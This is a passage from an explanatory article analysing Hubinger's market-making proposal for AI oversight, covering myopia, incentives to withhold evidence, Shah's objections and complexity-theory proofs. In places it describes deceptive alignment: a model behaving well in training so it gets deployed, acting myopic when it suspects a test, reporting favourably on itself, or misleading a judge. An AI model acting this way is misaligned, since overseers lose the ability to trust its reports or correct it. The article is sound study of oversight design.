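Cross-examination does nothing to keep the market maker honest, and the market maker is the model that people will use. Hubinger therefore adds another term to its loss, to check during training that it is *myopic*, meaning that it cares only about its loss at the current step and does not plan ahead. He proposes that the market maker do this check itself, with access to its own internal workings. It predicts what the judge would conclude about it after hearing all the arguments, and an unfavorable prediction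 raises its loss. The trader gets a similar term, also with the market maker as overseer. Hubinger hopes that the oversight will improve along with the market maker's predictions, provided that the training questions include many about oversight.

Because the market maker inspects itself, a model that had already learned to deceive would have an incentive to report favourably on itself. Hubinger's answer is to detect planning as soon as it begins to appear and train it away before the model becomes capable of deceiving anyone. That requires the market maker to be competent at inspecting neural networks early in its own training, and he gives no evidence that it would be.

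### Hubinger's claims and the open questions

Hubinger assesses market making on both outer and inner alignment. *Outer alignment* is whether the objective is a good one, assuming that the model really pursues it. *Inner alignment* is whether training produces a model that does pursue it. He thinks there is a reasonably strong argument that market making does at least as well as debate on outer alignment, though persuasive false arguments are a risk in both. For inner alignment, he counts it as an advantage that developers can check for myopia one step at a time, and as a disadvantage that they have to get two models right instead of one.

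He was plainer about the limits when replying to comments. He said that he had no solution to inner alignment and was proposing an objective that seemed worth aiming for. For questions that would take the judge far longer to settle than any in training, he guessed that scaling up the methods of the time would produce a model that tried to trick its users. He said it was "still pretty unknown" whether his combination of oversight and cross-examination could enforce the kind of myopia he wanted.

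He also wrote in his post that developers could quite likely train both models by fine-tuning ordinary language models, but that it was unclear how effective the training would be. Ideally, the market maker would become better than the original language model at predicting what a person thinks after seeing the relevant arguments. He thought experiments on this would be highly valuable. He left open how useful such predictions are, but expected a system that only answers questions to be enough if the main uses of advanced AI are tasks like advising chief executives or helping researchers.

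Testing the prediction requires step 6, in which both models learn from the outcome. Two later implementations leave it out. Holmes's *Demonstration of AI Safety via Market Making*, a prize-winning course project from 2024, used openly available models for both roles but had not yet implemented the reinforcement learning or the model updates. In *From Competition to Coordination*, Gho, Muppavarapu and colleagues (2025) prompted existing models to act as market maker and trader, without training either. A market maker without this training may revise its price sensibly when it reads the second fact, but it has not been rewarded for opening at 0.2.

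## Why the trader must not plan ahead

If Hubinger's trader maximizes its total reward over several rounds, it can profit by spacing out its evidence, or by misleading the market maker first and correcting it later. This problem predates Hubinger's procedure, and *AI safety via market making* addresses it by requiring the trader, like the market maker, to be myopic.

### Paying a liar for each change of mind

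Katja Grace's *How to buy a truth from a liar* imagines an employer who wants the answer to a yes-or-no question and knows an informant who has plenty of evidence, but doesn't trust them. The employer can check that each piece of evidence is genuine, but not what the informant has left out, so the informant can probably make a case for either answer by choosing what to show. Grace proposes paying the informant every time the employer's conclusion changes within an agreed period.

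Suppose the employer is about to finish with the wrong conclusion. The informant could earn another payment by showing the remaining evidence and changing the employer's mind once more. Grace infers that an informant who wants the money will leave the employer with the right conclusion, though perhaps without all the evidence. She thinks the scheme also works for questions about what somebody should do, because the informant doesn't have to share the employer's values.

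The employer could cheat by listening to everything and never admitting to a change of mind. To prevent this, Grace suggests that the employer commit to act or bet on their current stated belief if the period ends without further evidence. Hubinger's market maker gains nothing by ignoring an argument that persuades the judge, because doing so would increase its loss.

The AI safety researcher Paul Christiano also considered Grace's scheme. According to Hubinger, he eventually judged it untenable because an informant who plans ahead would split the information into arbitrarily small pieces to get the most money.

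Suppose, for example, that 50 documents bear on a claim, and each moves the judge's belief up or down by one percentage point. The market maker can't tell which way a document will move the belief until it reads the document. The price starts at 0.50, and 28 documents raise it while 22 lower it. A trader that hands over all 50 at once moves the price to 0.56 and earns 0.06. A trader that hands them over one by one, in the order they were filed, moves the price by 0.01 fifty times and earns 0.50.

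The trader would earn even more if it could divide the same evidence into smaller pieces. With 200 pieces, each would move the price by about half a point, for a total of 1.00. When each piece could point either way, the total grows with the square root of the number of pieces, so it has no upper limit as long as the rounds continue. Splitting earns nothing extra when all the evidence points the same way and the market maker states what the judge believes at that moment, because three steps of 0.1 earn the same as one step of 0.3.

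Under Grace's scheme, the employer pays for changes of conclusion rather than for movements in a probability, but an informant could arrange the 50 documents so that the employer switches between Yes and No 22 times before ending, correctly, on Yes. Grace's claim about the final conclusion still holds, but the employer pays far too much and waits a long time. Delay is a bigger problem in Hubinger's procedure, because the rounds may run out while the trader is still holding evidence.

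### What myopia prevents

In the earlier example of two facts that push the price in opposite directions, a trader earns 0.3 + 0.2 = 0.5 by releasing them separately and 0.1 by releasing them together. A trader that plans ahead will separate them, and so will a myopic one, because the first fact alone earns 0.3. Hubinger likewise expects a myopic trader to reveal at once everything that pushes the price in its chosen direction, but not the facts that push the other way. Those come out only because the next step rewards the trader for them.

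Planning changes the trader's behaviour when a document's meaning depends on context. Suppose the judge puts the probability that a company bribed an official at 0.2. An invoice for consultancy work makes the payment look ordinary and lowers the probability to 0.1. A second document shows that the consultants never did any work. It means little without the invoice, but the two together raise the probability to 0.7.

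A myopic trader presents both documents at once and earns 0.5. A trader that plans ahead earns 0.1 by presenting the invoice first, then 0.6 by revealing the second document, for a total of 0.7. In doing so, it deliberately moves the judge away from what the full evidence supports for one round. These figures assume an untrained market maker that states the judge's current belief. A trained one might anticipate the second document.

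### Per-step and per-episode myopia

An *episode* is the whole exchange on one question, from the opening price to the judge's final belief. A trader with *per-step myopia* maximizes only the reward for its current argument. A trader with *per-episode myopia* may plan over all the rounds on the current question but gives no weight to rewards on other questions. The trader that holds back the second document is myopic per episode but not per step.

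Per-episode myopia is meant to prevent *deceptive alignment*, in which a model behaves well during training so that developers will deploy it, and then pursues some other aim. A model that cares only about the current episode gains nothing from this. Hubinger thinks even ordinary reinforcement learning probably needs per-episode myopia for this reason, and almost any approach will need some kind of myopia. He therefore regards the need for a myopic trader as "more of a feature than a bug".

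Hubinger thinks per-step myopia is easier to enforce. In AI debate, a debater has to plan over several turns, so an inspector who looks inside the model will find planning whether or not something is wrong. The inspector has to work out whether the planning stops at the end of the debate or continues into the next one, which he considers very difficult. In market making, the inspector only has to detect whether the model plans over several steps at all.

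This advantage may be smaller than it sounds. A trader writes an argument one word at a time, and the first sentence of a good argument often sets up a point made in the last. An inspector would therefore have to distinguish planning within an argument, which is harmless, from planning across arguments. The inspector would still have to determine where the planning stops, though over a much shorter distance.

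The market maker is even harder to inspect, because its job requires it to anticipate later arguments. Hubinger notes in a footnote that pure prediction isn't automatically myopic, since a prediction can affect whether it comes true. The trader can quote the market maker's answers, so those answers can influence the judge's final belief. The market maker's minimum loss per step is 0.500 if the judge ends at 0.2, but 0.098 if the judge ends at 0.02. A market maker that planned ahead would therefore have an incentive to steer the judge towards certainty, justified or not. To avoid this, it should predict as if its own output had no effect.

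### Shah's objection

Rohin Shah, an AI safety researcher who commented on the post, argued that even a trader that wants only its immediate reward may have a reason to withhold information. In the outcome Hubinger hopes for, the market maker gives the right answer from the start and the trader never earns anything. Shah's example involved counting coin flips, but the two facts also illustrate his point.

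Suppose the trader always presents the first fact, but presents the second only half the time. The judge ends at 0.2 with the second fact and at 0.4 without it. A market maker trained against this trader will set the price at the average, 0.3, after reading the first fact. The price then moves by 0.1 whether or not the trader presents the second fact. If the trader always presented both facts, the market maker would already be at 0.2 after the first, and the trader would earn nothing from the second. So if the market maker always adapts to the trader's strategy, the trader earns more at that step by withholding the second fact at random than by always presenting it.

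Hubinger replied that he would not call this trader myopic. By the time the trader chooses an argument, the market maker has finished learning and the price is fixed. Withholding a fact now can't change what the market maker learned earlier. Withholding helps the trader only if it treats its choice as settling a general strategy that the market maker has already responded to.

Hubinger put the distinction in terms of decision theory. Causal decision theory (CDT) evaluates an action by its effects. Evidential decision theory (EDT) also counts what the choice indicates about things it can't affect, and updateless decision theory (UDT) chooses the strategy that would have been best to adopt in advance. Hubinger wants CDT with a myopic objective, and said Shah was describing something more like EDT or UDT with a myopic objective.

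Hubinger's reason applies beyond market making. He holds that a model with a myopic objective can still be deceptive if it takes non-causal effects into account. Versions of the model at different steps might in effect cooperate, each giving up some reward because it expects the others to do the same. He thinks a fully causal myopic model can't be deceptive.

However, the stricter definition doesn't guarantee disclosure. Suppose a fully trained market maker has received the first fact and stays at 0.2 because it predicts that the second will follow. If this is the last round and the developer uses the judge's belief as the final price, the trader earns nothing by presenting the second fact but earns 0.2 by withholding it, because the judge then ends at 0.4. A purely causal trader that maximizes only its payoff from this step would therefore withhold the fact.

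Shah also pointed out that such cases are hard to analyse because the trader's arguments affect the situation it faces in the next round, but training is supposed to make it ignore this. The procedure is therefore neither a standard two-player game nor a standard problem for a single planner.

### Withholding and bluffing in ordinary markets

Under the LMSR, a trader who is alone in the market gains nothing by releasing information in pieces. If the trader moves the price from p₀ to p₁ and then to p₂, and the market settles as Yes, the profits add up to

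b ln(p₁/p₀) + b ln(p₂/p₁) = b ln(p₂/p₀)

The intermediate price cancels out whether the market settles as Yes or No. Under Hubinger's reward, moving the price up and moving it back down both earn something instead of cancelling.

Once several people trade, each can profit from the others' mistakes. *Gaming Prediction Markets* (Chen, Dimitrov and colleagues, 2010) analyses LMSR markets in which each trader has private information, called a *signal*, and may trade more than once. A trader *bets truthfully* by moving the price to their real belief at the first opportunity, and *bluffs* by betting against their own information to mislead later traders and profit from their errors. Whether truthful betting is more profitable than bluffing depends on how the traders' signals are related.

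In one example from Chen and colleagues, traders bet on whether a manufacturer used good or poor materials. A product breaks in the first month with probability 0.01 if the materials are good and 0.1 if they are poor. Each trader has bought one product and knows whether it broke. These signals are *conditionally independent*, meaning that someone who already knew the quality of the materials could learn nothing about one buyer's product from another's. Chen and colleagues prove that truthful betting is then an equilibrium, so no trader can gain by departing from it while the others keep to it. It is also the only equilibrium, so bluffing is not a concern.

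Waiting costs money here because the signals carry some of the same information. Suppose good and poor materials are equally likely at first, b is 100, and a buyer's product has broken. The buyer expects to make 38.9 dollars by trading immediately, but only 37.8 by waiting until a second buyer has traded on their own experience alone.

Truthful betting is no longer an equilibrium when the signals are *unconditionally independent*, provided that each signal always adds information to the others. Unconditional independence means that one trader's signal gives no information about another's until the outcome is known, as in Chen and colleagues' example of an election market in which each trader knows their own vote.

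A small invented market shows why. Anna and Ben each see one fair coin, and the probability of Yes is 0.8 if both coins show heads, 0.6 if both show tails and 0.3 if they differ. Anna trades first, then Ben, then Anna again. The price starts at 0.50 and b is 100. Anna sees heads, so she believes the probability of Yes is 0.55, whereas tails would have made it 0.45. If Ben assumes that her first trade reflects her true belief, her expected profits in dollars are as follows.

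| Anna's first trade | Profit on first trade | Profit on second trade | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Honest, to 0.55 | 0.5 | 0 | 0.5 |
| Bluff, to 0.45 | −1.5 | 35.9 | 34.4 |

After the bluff, Ben thinks Anna saw tails. If he has heads, he moves the price to 0.3 when the right price is 0.8. If he has tails, he moves it to 0.6 when the right price is 0.3. Either way, his trade reveals his coin to Anna, who corrects the price and takes the profit. Ben would stop trusting her trades once he understood this, so Anna's honest trading and Ben's trust can't both last.

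If signals are unconditionally independent and trading continues indefinitely, no equilibrium reveals all the information within a finite number of trades. Chen and colleagues propose paying less for later trades. They prove that the gap between the market price and the price that all the signals together would justify then shrinks exponentially.

Evidence in an oversight question isn't always the first kind of signal, even when the question has a definite answer, such as whether the company broke the law. The two facts would be conditionally independent only if the second changed the odds by the same factor whether or not the judge knew the first. But the second fact cuts the odds by more than 60 per cent after the first, and changes them by less than a quarter on its own. The theorem that guarantees honest trading therefore doesn't cover these facts.

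Ostrovsky (2012), in *Information Aggregation in Dynamic Markets with Strategic Traders*, shows that whether strategic traders still bring the price to the right value depends on the contract. Roughly, a contract is *separable* if, for any shared starting beliefs that leave its value uncertain, at least one trader could receive a signal that changes their estimate of that value. For separable contracts, the price converges in every equilibrium to the value that the traders would calculate by pooling their information. This result requires neither of the two kinds of independence, nor lower payments for later trades.

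Suppose two traders each see one of two fair coins. A contract that pays if both coins show heads is separable. A trader who sees tails knows it is worthless, and one who sees heads values it at 0.50 rather than 0.25. A contract that pays if the coins match is not separable. Whatever either trader sees, the chance of a match is still one half, so neither has a reason to trade and the price stays at 0.50, even though together they know whether the coins match.

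Ostrovsky's result is about the price as trading nears its end, with infinitely many, ever shorter trading periods. When the number of periods is finite and there is one strategic trader, he shows that the last price gets arbitrarily close to the true value as that number grows. With several strategic traders, he needs a further condition. Later work also finds the result fragile. Galanis and Mikhalishchev (2024), in *Information Aggregation with Costly Information Acquisition*, note that a small change in the traders' private information can make a separable contract non-separable, though nearly all contracts work if traders can buy extra signals cheaply enough. Galanis, Ioannou and Kotronis (2019) show that separable contracts can fail when some traders have imprecise beliefs and dislike unknown probabilities, and confirm this in an experiment.

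Even without these complications, the theorem wouldn't apply to Hubinger's procedure. Ostrovsky's traders earn more for a more accurate price, so they earn less if they leave a known error uncorrected, whereas Hubinger's trader earns the same for moving the price away from the truth as for moving it back.

### Checking a trained model

Smaller rewards for later rounds would also discourage some planning in Hubinger's procedure. Suppose each round's reward counts for β times as much as the one before. In the invoice example, a trader that plans ahead compares 0.5 for presenting both documents immediately with 0.1 + 0.6β for separating them, so it presents both immediately if β is below two thirds. No value of β helps in the example with two opposing facts, because even a myopic trader separates them.

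Setting β to zero gives the per-step reward that Hubinger proposes. When Shah asked how to train a trader to be myopic in the causal sense, Hubinger suggested starting with a policy gradient algorithm, which makes outputs more likely when they have earned a high reward. Applying it to one step at a time gives the model no incentive to plan, but he acknowledged that this doesn't guarantee a myopic model.

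A developer could also reintroduce the incentive by accident, by training several traders and keeping the one with the highest total reward per question. In the invoice example, they would keep the trader that earned 0.7 instead of the one that earned 0.5.

The invoice example could serve as a behavioural test, because a trader that gives up 0.4 now to gain 0.6 later is clearly planning ahead. Passing the test would prove much less, because a deceptive model that wanted developers to deploy it would choose the myopic answer whenever it suspected a test. Hubinger therefore also wants to inspect the model's internal workings, but he reported no trial of this. Neither Holmes's project nor the experiment by Gho and colleagues trained a trader whose myopia anyone could check, so Hubinger's case that per-step myopia is easier to verify still rests on argument alone.

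## What a stable price would mean, and whether prices become stable

Even if both models are as myopic as Hubinger wants, a user of the finished market maker has to know what its price means. A stable price estimates what the judge would believe after hearing every argument the trader could make. In *AI safety via market making*, Hubinger calls this belief a sort of *reflective equilibrium*, a philosopher's term for views that further reflection would leave unchanged.

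His reasoning depends on how good the trader is. The trader looks for the argument that would move the price most, so if its best argument barely moves the price, no other single argument should move it much either. But a weak trader may miss an argument that would have moved the price. The price can also be stable because the market maker is unresponsive. If the market maker outputs 0.5 whatever the arguments, the price never moves, even if the judge always ends at 0.9. The market maker's loss at each step is then 0.693, compared with 0.325 for one that outputs 0.9. A developer therefore has to wait for the price to stop moving and also compare it with the judge's final belief.

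### From the judge's belief to the truth

Let p be the stable price, h the judge's final belief, and T the truth, which is 1 or 0. The error in the price has two parts:

|p − T| ≤ |p − h| + |h − T|

Training reduces the first part. Neither model's loss includes T, so the second part shrinks only if hearing more arguments brings the judge closer to the truth.

Suppose that the company in the records example broke no law. The judge's belief starts at 0.2, and an argument that misapplies an accounting rule raises it to 0.8. The correct rebuttal depends on technical details that the judge only half follows, so it lowers the belief only to 0.7. Nothing else the trader can say changes the belief, so the price settles at 0.7. A market maker that could tell the company was innocent would lose 2.11 if it stated 0.05, but only 0.61 if it stated 0.7.

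One such case doesn't make the judge unreliable. If 70 per cent of the claims that settle at 0.7 are true, users can treat the price as the probability that a claim is true. But if judges regularly find the misapplied rule more convincing than the rebuttal, most accusations of this type will be false even though their prices settle at 0.7. Further training will then only make the market maker better at reproducing this systematic error.

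Hubinger accepts that false arguments may win in this way, even if the model reports the judge's equilibrium perfectly and the judge has heard every counterargument. He thinks his equilibrium is probably better than debate's, because his trader can raise any position, while a debate covers only the two that the debaters defend. He says he does not believe this very strongly, and he offers no proof.

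A price can also stop moving because the judge has stopped reading arguments. Ofer, one of the commenters, imagined a first argument that drastically changes the judge's belief and also persuades the judge to read nothing further. If that argument moves the judge's belief from 0.2 to 0.9, it stays at 0.9 whatever the later arguments contain, and the market maker learns to open at 0.9. The price then reflects only the first argument. Ofer noted that debate seems to have the same problem.

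Some questions may take too long to settle. Another commenter gave the example of asking an educated person in 1690, "Is liberal democracy a good idea?" People still disagree about it after centuries of argument. If training always stopped after a fixed number of rounds, the market maker would learn to predict an opinion the judge was still forming, which might depend mostly on the judge's background and psychology.

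Hubinger intends training to continue until the price converges. The commenter suggested that developers would then have to discard questions whose prices took too long to converge, leaving only the quicker ones for training. If the prices for all of these converged within 20 rounds, a model that predicts the judge's belief after exactly 50 rounds would fit the training data as well as one that predicts the belief at convergence. The two models would differ only on harder questions. Hubinger would call the first model a failure of inner alignment, though he finds the distinction murky. He thinks that which model training would produce depends on facts about neural networks that nobody yet knows.

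### Shah's coin example

Shah doubted that training would lead to a stable price at all, and illustrated this with coins. Somebody has flipped N coins, and the question is how many came up heads. The market maker and the trader can see all of them. The judge can look at only one coin per argument, and estimates the total as

known heads + (number of unseen coins) / 2

This is a sensible estimate if the trader picks the coins at random. Each head the trader reveals raises the estimate by 0.5, and each tail lowers it by 0.5.

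Suppose there are 1,000 coins, of which 520 show heads, and the exchange lasts ten rounds. The price is now a predicted count instead of a probability. If the trader reveals coins at random, the judge's final estimate averages 500.2, so a well-trained market maker opens at that price. It can't predict which coin will come next, so its price rises by about 0.48 after a head and falls by about 0.52 after a tail. The trader earns about 5 over the ten rounds. In the outcome Hubinger hopes for, the market maker would open at 520 and stay there, and the trader would earn nothing.

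The trader earns its reward by being unpredictable. If it always revealed heads, the judge would end at 505, the market maker would learn to open at 505, and no coin would move the price.

Shah was less sure what would happen if there were enough rounds to reveal every coin, but guessed that the trader would withhold coins at random. Hubinger rejected that strategy as not myopic.

This reply doesn't cover the case with more coins than rounds, as a single round shows. If the market maker expects a head, it opens at 500.5, and the trader earns 1 by revealing a tail, which moves the judge to 499.5. If it expects a tail, it opens at 499.5, and the trader earns 1 by revealing a head. The trader has no preference only when the opening price is 500, where it earns 0.5 with either coin. The market maker will stay at 500 only if the trader reveals heads and tails equally often. Game theorists call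 this pattern *matching pennies*. The trader needs no foresight and no theory about how the market maker learned, because it only has to choose the coin that moves the current price most, as Hubinger's strict definition of myopia requires.

In this one-round game, the market maker correctly predicts, on average, where the judge ends (499.5 or 500.5), but it is wrong about the coins by 20. Two models that learn by small adjustments may also keep circling the balanced point without settling on it.

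Later in the discussion, Shah made the general point that each time the market maker learns to predict the final belief well, the trader may have reason to switch to different arguments. The only equilibrium may then be a random mixture of strategies, in which the market maker gives the true answer only some of the time. He thought this likely because it requires only that, for every answer, including the true one, the trader can say something that would make the judge give a different one.

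Shah's arithmetic for the coin example is correct if the judge follows his rule, but he only guessed at the wider conclusion that the training would not converge to the truth even with unlimited data, model capacity and exploration. He also expected that one could prove convergence for debate, because one debater's gain is the other's loss, but he gave no proof. He talked about writing a short program to test the coin example but reported no result in the discussion.

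### Adding N numbers

Hubinger also replied that the arguments need not fit into the available rounds if the trader can quote the market maker's own answers, as in the earlier example of the long list of numbers. That example came out of a disagreement with Shah about how much the judge must check under each procedure.

Suppose the list has N = 1,024 numbers. In a debate, one model states a total for the whole list and for each half. If the overall total is false, at least one half's total must be false too, and the opponent points to it. The first model then splits that half in the same way. After ten splits, the disagreement is about a single number, which the judge can look up after following only ten of a possible 1,023 steps. In market making without quotations, the judge has no reason to trust the trader's claim about half the list, so the trader has to present all 1,023 additions.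 The length of a debate therefore grows with the logarithm of N, while the length of a market-making transcript grows with N.

Shah generalised this with an analogy from complexity theory, which classifies yes-or-no problems by the resources a computer needs to solve them. The class P contains the problems a computer can solve in *polynomial time*, where the number of steps grows no faster than some fixed power of the input size n, such as n³. The judge stands for a polynomial-time computer.

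NP contains the problems for which every "yes" answer has a proof that such a computer can check in polynomial time, even if finding the proof is much harder. For example, a completed sudoku grid is quick to check, even if it is large. Shah compares market making to NP because the trader has to supply a complete argument and the judge has to reach the right conclusion from it.

PSPACE contains the problems that a computer can solve with a polynomial amount of memory, however long it takes. One such problem is deciding whether the first player can force a win in a game with a limited number of moves. A proof that the player can may have to include a good answer to every possible reply, which can make it far too long to read. Shah compares debate to PSPACE because the judge sees only one line of play and decides which side argued better. Most researchers believe PSPACE is larger than NP, but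 nobody has proved it.

If Shah is right, market making can answer fewer questions than debate when their transcripts are the same length, and it takes more resources to train when its transcripts are longer.

### Letting arguments cite the market maker

Hubinger answered with a proof about the list of numbers. Suppose that the judge listens to only two kinds of argument:

1. The sum of a list with one number is that number.
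2. The sum of a longer list is z, because the market maker's most likely answer is x for the first half and y for the second half, and x + y = z.

Suppose the market maker has to sum the list 3, 8, 5, 4. If it gives a wrong sum for the list containing only 3, a trader can move it with the first argument. A market maker that a trader can't exploit must therefore be right about each number on its own. It must also be right about 3 and 8 together, because otherwise the trader could quote its answers for the two numbers and let the judge add them. The same goes for 5 and 4. If it answers 19 for the whole list, the trader quotes 11 and 9, and the judge concludes 20. If it answers 20, the trader has no argument that the judge would accept. By the same reasoning, the market maker has to be right about lists of any length, and the judge never does more than one addition per question.

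In July 2020, Hubinger extended this to whole complexity classes in *Alignment proposals and complexity classes*. He assumes that the judge works in polynomial time and can consult the models, and that the models are as powerful as necessary. A proposal *accesses* a class if the judge can follow a strategy under which every optimal model answers every problem in the class correctly, even if the judge can't verify the answers.

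In this method, the judge checks one step of a long computation. The trader claims that a program is in a certain state at step i, and cites the market maker's answers about step i − 1. The judge checks that the earlier state leads to the claimed one. A computation with 2¹⁰⁰⁰ steps would take far longer than the age of the universe, but each step's number has at most 302 digits, so the judge can read a question about any step. A few days later, in *Weak HCH accesses EXP*, Hubinger found that the method also works for *amplification*, in which a model learns to imitate a person who can consult the model. His updated list includes the following.

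| Class | Yes-or-no problems in it | Proposals |
|---|---|---|
| PSPACE | Solvable with polynomial memory | Debate |
| EXP | Solvable in exponential time | Market making, basic amplification |
| NEXP | Every "yes" has a proof that a computer can check in exponential time | Debate with cross-examination |
| R | Solvable by some program that always finishes | Market making with pointers, amplification with pointers |

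A *pointer* refers to a text that may be too long for the judge to read, but the judge can look up a particular place in it. All the entries are lower bounds, so a proposal may reach further than the table shows. The two posts don't contradict Shah's comparison with NP, because that comparison concerns arguments that don't rely on the market maker's answers.

Hubinger's proof about sums is complete under its assumptions. He also gives the argument for R in full, but for EXP he omits one induction that he calls simple but tedious, so that argument is a detailed sketch. He wrote that he was reasonably confident in the proofs but was not a complexity theorist.

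None of the proofs establishes that training would find the optimal market maker. One commenter objected that nobody can build a machine that solves problems outside P at scale, so nobody can build the market maker that the proofs describe, and showing that this ideal model is safe doesn't show that anything a developer could train is safe. The objection relies on an unproven belief in the case of PSPACE, that PSPACE is larger than P, but EXP is proven to be larger than P. Another commenter replied that trained models will always fall short of the optimum, but that knowing the optimum still helps, just as a proof that a learning algorithm converges under ideal conditions gives some reason to trust it. On that view, the proofs can help identify a scheme that would fail even with perfect models, but they are weak evidence that market making would work with real ones.

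### Circular support

Shah agreed that the market maker could solve any computable problem in the limit, if the judge trusts its answers and the training doesn't break. He thought the training would break, because the judge would be accepting answers that nobody had checked.

The sums avoid this problem because each argument refers to shorter lists, and eventually to single numbers that the judge can look up. Other arguments may be circular. In Shah's example, the trader argues that 8 − 5 = 2 because the market maker's answer to 2 + 5 is 8. When asked about 2 + 5, it argues that the sum is 8 because the market maker's answer to 8 − 5 is 2. Each equation follows from the other, but both are false. A person would immediately notice that they are false, so Shah asks readers to imagine equations so long that the judge can check the algebra connecting them but not the equations themselves.

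A circle also makes a stable price less meaningful. Suppose the judge's belief in claim A equals the market maker's price for claim B, and vice versa. The prices are then stable at any pair of equal values, including 0 and 0 or 1 and 1. The judge's final belief matches the price in every case, so the loss does not favor the true pair over the false one. Hubinger noted that a circle in amplification can also allow several stable answers, and that whatever selects one of them may then have a lot of power over the result.

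He thought the judge could in theory always insist on arguments that lead to smaller claims, at least for anything a computer can work out. Shah replied that real judges would not manage this, and compared the idea to saying that a person could in theory write down a perfect reward function for everything they want.

A third participant was more hopeful about arithmetic. If the judge knows that a partly trained market maker is more reliable on short lists, arguments from short lists will be more convincing, and correct answers should spread from short lists to long ones. The participant conceded that this is less natural outside computation, which Shah said was his main point. For example, it is unclear which claims are simpler than "the company's payment was a bribe", since the payment and the official's decision may each look suspicious because of the other.

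Errors can accumulate even without circles. A commenter pointed out that the more answers an argument depends on, the more likely one of them is wrong, in which case training may not reward the correct total. If each of the 1,023 additions has a one-in-a-thousand chance of introducing an error, and errors carry over to the longer lists, the market maker completes the whole list without an error only 36 per cent of the time.

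The judge also has to ignore everything except the approved arguments. Shah gave the example of a list of 100 numbers that sum to about 1,000. The trader claims to have picked two at random, 20 and 30, and suggests a total of 25 × 100 = 2,500, but it actually chose two of the largest. If this influences the judge even slightly, the trader has a reason to do it. Hubinger expected that a later argument would correct the judge, so the trader would gain nothing from the trick in the long run. He also pointed out that the trader could save space by quoting the market maker's opinion on whether the judge should believe a given argument, but this again relies on the market maker being right.

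Hubinger suggested sometimes training on the smaller questions themselves, so that the judge would check some of the answers that other arguments rely on. This would take more of the judge's time. Hubinger found it plausible that in practice some other argument would always break a circle, and he and Shah wanted to see experiments. In debate, an opponent can expose a circle if it is short enough to fit into the transcript, which Shah considered an advantage over market making and amplification.

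### The marginal-value mechanism

The difficulty in the coin example arises partly because the trader is rewarded for any movement of the price, whether or not it helps the judge. In 2026, Pallavi Sudhir and Tran-Thanh proposed a reward that removes this incentive by paying for improvements in the judge's decision instead. They also state a theorem about where their game ends.

They call their scheme the *marginal-value mechanism*. Let U(x) be the uncertain value of a decision x, and xₙ the decision that the judge would make after the nth copy of the model has added its information. All the copies have the same knowledge. The nth copy's reward is the judge's final estimate of

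U(xₙ) − U(xₙ₋₁) − cost of the addition

When the rewards of all the copies are added up, the intermediate decisions cancel out, leaving the judge's estimate of how much better the last decision is than the first, minus the costs. A fixed group of copies could therefore raise its total reward by agreeing to stop when the judge most overestimates the improvement. For this reason, Pallavi Sudhir and Tran-Thanh set no limit on the number of copies, so another can always join and profit by correcting the mistake.

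The theorem concerns *subgame-perfect equilibria*, in which each copy makes its best choice at every point in the game, given that all later copies will do the same. An addition *extends* the information so far if it would be profitable if the exchange ended there. A first piece of information is *inextensible* if every extension of it has an answer that leaves the other side without a profitable reply, possibly after several more exchanges. It is like a winning position in chess, where the player has a good answer to every move. According to the theorem, only the first copy adds anything in equilibrium, and what it presents is inextensible. Among the inextensible options, it chooses the one that looks most valuable to a judge who has seen only that information.

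The proof works backwards from the end of the game. If nobody can profitably extend the information, the next copy does best by adding nothing. The copy before it can therefore work out which additions would survive, and so on back to the first copy. The proof is short and leaves some details open. Working backwards requires a last move, but the game has no fixed length. The definition also counts additions that exactly break even, which adding nothing always does, so it needs a stricter condition. These gaps look fixable if every addition carries at least some minimum penalty.

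The theorem also assumes an ideal judge, who draws the correct conclusion from whatever information they have. The copies can mislead this judge only by leaving information out. The theorem doesn't cover the judge who found a misapplied accounting rule more convincing than the rebuttal.

### The cost of defending a true claim

Even with an ideal judge, the first copy may not present a correct claim. In the counterexample from Pallavi Sudhir and Tran-Thanh, the judge chooses between options 0 and 1. The better option is worth 1 and the other is worth nothing. The judge initially favours option 0. The first fact favours option 1, the second reverses this, and the third reverses it again, so option 1 is better given all the information. The first two facts cost almost nothing to present, and the third costs 100.

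| The first copy presents | What the next copy does | The judge chooses | First copy's reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | Nothing | 0 | 0 |
| The first fact | Adds the second fact | 0 | about −1 |
| All three facts | Nothing | 1 | about −99 |

The first copy does best by staying silent, and the judge makes the wrong choice. Presenting only the first fact fails because another copy can earn about 1 by adding the second fact, and nobody will give up 100 to answer that second fact for a gain of 1.

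If the third fact costs 0.5, a copy could answer the second fact with the third and make a profit of 0.5. Presenting the second fact would then lose a copy about 1, so no copy presents it. The first copy presents only the first fact and earns about 1, and the judge chooses correctly. No copy has to present the third fact, because the prospect of that reply is enough to deter copies from presenting the second. In this example, the judge chooses correctly if defending the correct answer costs less than the decision is worth.

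By the same reasoning, a misleading claim can go unrebutted. Suppose that a true but misleading fact makes the judge switch from the right option to the wrong one, and that the only rebuttal is worth 1 but costs 2 to produce. Nobody will rebut the fact, so it is inextensible. The judge, having seen nothing else, estimates that it improved the decision by 1 and pays for the first copy accordingly. The theorem still holds, because it concerns how valuable the information looks to the judge at the time. This is a serious limitation for oversight, because a misleading summary may take a minute to write, while finding the error may require reading hundreds of pages.

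Pallavi Sudhir and Tran-Thanh conclude that their mechanism doesn't achieve their ideal, which is for the model to give the best information in light of everything it knows. They hope for a weaker guarantee, which they have not proved, that the outcome falls short of the best one by no more than some measure of the cost of defending the correct information. If the limit were equal to that cost, it would allow a shortfall of up to 100 in the counterexample, where the judge can lose at most 1. Similar questions remain open for oversight protocols in general. AISI's *Computational Complexity Theory*, part of a research agenda from the UK's AI Security Institute, asks when such protocols have desirable equilibria, when these are provably impossible, and how to limit the error.

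## Ways to settle a question whose true answer is never observed

Training on the judge's final belief teaches the market maker to reproduce the judge's mistakes, so a developer may want to settle questions another way. There are several alternatives, and each makes the forecaster predict something different.

| Source of settlement | What the forecaster has to predict | Where it fails |
|---|---|---|
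| Delayed outcome | What eventually happens | The answer comes too late, or the forecaster cannot collect |
| Judge's verdict | What the judge concludes | The judge has a bias, or the wording is ambiguous |
| Random expert audit | What an expert would find | No expert can answer the question |
| Later trader's report | What later traders will believe | The traders share the same errors |
| Language model as resolver | What the model answers | The model lacks evidence, or has the forecaster's blind spots |

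When an outcome can be observed, it is the best way to settle a question. Lehmann (2025), in *Mechanisms for belief elicitation without ground truth*, points out that honesty is then the best strategy whatever other people report. Paying people according to one another's reports makes each person's best strategy depend on what the others report.

### Waiting for the outcome

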